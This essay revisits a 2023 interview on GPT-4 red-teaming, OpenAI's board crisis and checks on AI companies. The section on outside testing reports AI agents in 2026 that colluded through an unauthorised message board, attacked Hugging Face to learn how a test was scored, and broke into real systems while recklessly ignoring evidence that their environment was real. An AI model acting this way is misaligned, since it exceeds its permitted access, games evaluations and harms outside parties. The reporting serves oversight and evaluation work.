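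Wiblin changed his mind partly because the number of AI papers had been growing explosively before GPT-4, which suggested that specialists already knew what was coming. The release alerted everyone else, including the lawyers, political scientists and officials who would have to respond. He thought safety and governance work might have sped up proportionally more than capabilities work, since there had been so little of it before.

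That last point is weaker than it sounds, because Wiblin himself put capabilities about 100 times ahead of governance. If capabilities grew from 100 to 150 while governance grew from 1 to 3, governance would have grown much faster in proportion, but the gap would have widened from 99 to 147.

Christiano's position was between the two. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if ChatGPT had not caused so much excitement, a later model probably would have, leaving less time to prepare before AI became dangerous. He still guessed that the publicity had done more harm than good, though he was not sure. He thought later progress would erase half to two thirds of a year's delay in 2023, leaving four to six months, which he considered worth having because governments had begun to use the time.

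The disagreement depends heavily on whether chips would pile up during a pause. Christiano thought a pause would do harm if chipmakers kept expanding, but he doubted that they could without demand from AI. Since then, AI has become the main reason companies buy the most advanced chips, which strengthens his point. Releases like GPT-4 may therefore have contributed to the overhang by increasing demand for chips.

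Labenz's claim that workable methods are easy to find is more convincing, and it makes a long period of secrecy look unrealistic. There was therefore a good case for letting people use a model as limited as GPT-4. That case does not extend to training much stronger models. Labenz wanted people to use existing models widely and companies to pause scaling them up.

### Outside testing since 2023

OpenAI has dealt with several of his complaints. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested the 2024 model from early March to late June. The 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card* also includes results from outside red-teamers.

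The guidance has also improved, at least on paper. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that instructions to testers may cover a model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the risks to focus on and how to record results. Testers usually report in a set format so that OpenAI can turn their findings into automatic tests and run them on later models. Labenz had complained that nobody seemed to have done this with his phishing example.

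Ahmad and colleagues also give some support to OpenAI's defence that Labenz had seen the model at only one point in its development. They write that early access to a model without safeguards reveals its basic risks, but that the findings may be out of date by the time of release. OpenAI publicly answered his question about conditions for release in December 2023, when it published its Preparedness Framework, which set risk levels above which it would not release a model.

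Specialist organisations and government institutes now do much of the outside testing. ARC Evals already had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The tests have also become more dangerous. Labenz mostly typed requests and read the answers, but developers now test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the team that had found GPT-4 ineffective on its own in 2022, investigated the agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents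 had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the scoring worked.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Outside testers therefore need to check a company's test environment as well as its model, and need access to the records when something goes wrong.

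Larger red teams and better instructions would not protect a tester who, like Labenz, is removed for taking a concern to the board. California's law on large AI developers protects whistleblowers, but only employees who work on serious risks. A customer who tests a model as an outsider, as Labenz did, would probably still have to rely on the company's goodwill.

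## December: the OpenAI board crisis and who can restrain an AI company

Labenz told the story of the board member because OpenAI's directors had just fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost nobody could explain why. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI and had helped found it. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders.

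### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In a short statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and then, according to Fortune (2023), moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

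Sutskever later recalled in a deposition that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend, which would have put the leaders of the rival company Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and most of OpenAI's 700 or so employees signed a letter threatening to go. Sutskever signed it too. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary,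 joined him.

### Labenz's theory

Labenz guessed that two or three directors had doubted Altman for some time. He thought Altman had probably played things down on several occasions, though the directors had not caught him in an outright lie, and that they had slowly concluded he was not the person to trust with decisions about very powerful AI. In his account, the board could do nothing while it was split three against three. When Sutskever changed sides, the split became four against two, and the others acted at once in case he changed back.

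Labenz thought the most likely cause of Sutskever's change of mind was a recent technical advance at OpenAI, which the press was calling Q*.

Wiblin was more puzzled by the board's silence. Labenz offered three possible reasons for it:

- The directors' lawyers had told them to say nothing. Labenz took this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.
- They had lost trust gradually and had no single fact that would persuade an outsider. This came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.
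- They did not want to draw attention to a new advance.

He thought none of these excused the directors' silence. He argued that even a weak case would have served them better than none, and that if they were hiding an advance, their silence had led everyone to speculate about it.

In the introduction he recorded in December, Wiblin added that "basically every party to the dispute" denied that there was a specific disagreement about safety or strategy. He still thought the directors might have doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were approaching the work with enough seriousness and integrity.

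### Later evidence about the firing

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors' original statement had described their reasons accurately. But they concluded that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

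This supports Wiblin's caveat, though outsiders cannot check the review's reasoning because OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023).

Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, which closely resembles Labenz's story of a director who had never used GPT-4. She also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Gizmodo (2024) reported that two executives had shown the directors screenshots weeks before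 the firing, which they considered proof of his lying.

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever explained where much of this material came from. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until several directors had left for unrelated reasons and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

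Labenz was therefore right about the slow loss of trust and the four votes, but wrong about Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out long before November. It was the board's membership that had changed. The Q* theory also looks weak, because Sutskever described the memo as being about how Altman treated his colleagues.

The deposition was part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien report. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said that Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point. McCauley described repeated crises and said the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe their chief executive, according to Piedmont Exedra.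 Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the testimony of these four former colleagues, Altman said he did not know what they had said but disagreed with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Its verdict was about OpenAI's change of purpose, so it does not settle who was telling the truth about the firing.

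The four witnesses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they did not all reach their views independently. Sutskever had believed what Murati told him, including a story about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to pass an internal safety review, without checking it with the other people involved. In 2023 he thought he knew what had happened, but he later realised that he did not. This supports WilmerHale's criticism that the process was hasty. Toner and McCauley also had complaints that came from their own dealings with Altman rather than from Murati.

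The evidence also makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Directors who cannot believe what they are told about safety procedures cannot oversee safety, even if they object to no particular product. According to Republic World, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior did not help anyone pursue a large aim, such as building AGI safely. Wiblin's suggestion about seriousness and integrity fits this evidence better than a quarrel over safety or a purely personal falling-out.

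Gradual distrust has the most support of the three explanations for the silence. The directors may also have wanted to protect Murati, whom they had just put in charge, since publishing the screenshots could have exposed her. It is still unclear how much their lawyers influenced them.

### Whether anyone could press the off button

Wiblin read Labenz part of a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein about the crisis. Klein argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board existed so that somebody could shut the company down if necessary. He said the crisis had shown that "there is no off button", because the company could rebuild itself elsewhere and several rivals were making similar models. He concluded that restraining AI was a job for governments, and thought Biden's executive order might turn out to be the more important event of that autumn.

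Labenz agreed but thought Klein had left out the staff. They had forced the board to back down, and had a financial reason to do so, since many expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $90 billion. Altman could not make them work, and any of them could easily find another job. Labenz had been telling people at OpenAI that they were now "the last check". He thought 5 per cent of them, about 35 people, would be enough to get the world's attention if they said publicly that something was wrong and were willing to give up their jobs and shares.

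This check works only if employees know what they are building. Labenz had heard that OpenAI shared information freely inside the company, while Anthropic limited access to its most sensitive research to people who needed it. Limiting access protects against spies, but it also means fewer people know enough to object.

Wiblin at first agreed with Klein, but then objected that the board had never argued that OpenAI should stop anything, so nobody had really tested whether it could make the company stop. If the directors had presented good evidence of danger, he said, enough of the staff might have supported them.

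Later evidence partly supports him. Sutskever said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the firing, which may explain why the board made so little effort to persuade them. Not everyone who signed the staff letter did so out of confidence in Altman. According to a news story reposted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

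But Klein's point about rebuilding elsewhere still holds despite the objection. Microsoft was ready to take everyone, which made the threat to leave powerful but also meant that a mass departure would not have stopped the work. According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her reply makes sense if closing OpenAI would have ended a dangerous project, but in November 2023 the same people would probably have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Threatening to move together is enough to bring back a leader, but employees who want to stop a project must also refuse to continue it elsewhere and hope that nobody can replace them.

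Labenz's figure of 35 is still untested. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees, who all signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline three months earlier, but the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company.

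They had good reason to be careful, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The letter got wide coverage, but its signatories asked for protection in general. They did not make the threat Labenz had in mind, which was to resign over a particular model.

### The Superalignment pledge and the new structure

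In 2023, the best evidence that OpenAI could restrain itself was its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and fellow researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that July, to be used over four years. Labenz estimated that the pledge was worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundred million, and liked that it was specific enough for outsiders to hold the company to it.

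The pledge did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised fifth would be only 2 per cent of the new total. The team seems not to have received even that. Leike resigned in May 2024, just as OpenAI was dissolving the team, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never provided the promised fifth. OpenAI published no figures, so no outsider could have checked while the team existed.

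Campbell's own team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, lasted until late 2024. She told the court that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those who left, Piedmont Exedra reported.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but must also consider a stated public mission. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including a safety committee that can halt a model's release.

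David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law paid by Musk's side, testified at the trial that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in this deal and an earlier one without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. That answers the complaint about money, but Klein's complaint was about control, and the change probably makes little difference to that. OpenAI again has an off button on paper, but the company was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, so investors and staff would lose far more if anyone pressed it.

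A check inside one company would also leave its competitors free to continue. Labenz gave Altman credit for refusing to argue that China would build dangerous AI whatever America did. Wiblin, who had studied game theory, was tired of hearing that rivals can never agree to slow down. In a game played once, each side may do best by racing, but if a few players meet repeatedly and can see what the others are doing, each can slow down as long as the others do, and speed up if they cheat. Wiblin thought AI came close to this, because few organisations had enough chips and secrets leaked quickly, though he did not claim that an agreement would be easy.

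### Narrow systems, regulation and the case for AGI

Labenz mainly asked OpenAI to reconsider its goal. The company had recently made "AGI focus" its first core value and declared everything else out of scope. He called this focus ideological when the means of control still lagged so far behind.

He preferred narrow systems, each better than people at one kind of work and poor at others. OpenAI could offer a writing assistant, a coding assistant and perhaps 18 more, and let users choose. The idea comes from Eric Drexler, a researcher who proposed meeting the demand for advanced AI with many specialised services. Narrowness protects better against misalignment than against misuse. An AI that excels only at chemistry can still help a poisoner, but it would be much less able to deceive its overseers, raise money and evade shutdown, which together require a wide range of skills.

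Labenz admitted that he loved being able to ask ChatGPT anything, and that training on everything had produced the most capable models so far. Wiblin thought narrow systems could help gain a few useful years but were not a lasting solution, since someone would eventually build a general one. Labenz's view that good methods are easy to find supports Wiblin's point, because companies that build only narrow systems are relying on everyone else to do the same. The largest developers have since kept building general models.

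Labenz was much more sympathetic to OpenAI on regulation. Critics accused it of asking for rules that only a big company could meet. He thought this suspicion came largely from a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over free models. If so, OpenAI might well want regulation to give it an advantage.

Labenz replied that OpenAI had a large lead. Its revenue had grown about fiftyfold since 2022, to a rate of about $1.5 billion a year. On MMLU, a broad test of university-level knowledge, GPT-4 scored about 87 out of 100, and its nearest competitors scored 80 or just below. OpenAI was also asking for oversight of only the largest training runs. Labenz guessed that perhaps ten companies would reach the executive order's reporting threshold within two years. When a guest on his podcast complained about the threshold,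 they worked out that the guest's largest model was about 1,000 times too small to reach it.

The point about size is the better of the two. A market leader can also gain from rules that slow its challengers, so OpenAI's lead does not clear it of the charge. Neither view fits its later conduct very well, because in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules.

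Near the end of the interview, Wiblin argued against banning AGI forever. He thought artificial minds might one day enjoy life more deeply than people can, and might use parts of the universe that humans will never reach. He said it would be "selfish and parochial" to rule that out permanently. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, so stopping it would not eliminate all risk. He still wanted a couple of extra years to prepare.

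Labenz largely agreed, and explained why a delay would do little harm. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the greatest threat to humanity's survival, followed by engineered pandemics, with natural disasters far behind. If all dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), waiting three years adds about 0.3 per cent. If safety research in those years cuts the risk from AI from 5 per cent to 4, waiting is clearly worth it. The calculation leaves out what people would lose by getting AI's benefits later, and under a permanent ban that loss would never end. Wiblin's argument therefore works against a ban but hardly at all against a pause. His main worry about pausing was that some less careful group would go ahead anyway.

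### Breakthroughs and eureka moments

Labenz believed AGI was close. He described GPT-4 as a base camp for the final climb. He said one more breakthrough might be enough, and that it was very hard to imagine needing more than three. Later, with the rumours about Q* in mind, he said that needing more than two would surprise him.

He never defined a breakthrough, so the forecast is hard to score. As a possible example, he described a language model that could search through different lines of reasoning and pick the best. In September 2024, OpenAI released a related model, o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers. If o1 counts as one breakthrough, his forecast has done reasonably well so far. But AI does not yet outperform people at most economically valuable work, and nobody knows how many more advances that will take.

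His remark that GPT-4 had no "eureka moments" is easier to check. In the second half of the interview, which 80,000 Hours released in January 2024, he clarified that he meant general systems. Narrow systems had already surprised experts, AlphaGo with a famous move in the board game Go and AlphaFold by predicting the shapes of proteins. He said a general AI that made its own discoveries would "totally change the game", and he wanted people to watch for it.

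Labenz was right about GPT-4, but by late 2026 general systems had passed that limit in mathematics by proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas a new idea for a cancer drug, Labenz's example of what GPT-4 could not produce, would need years of trials.
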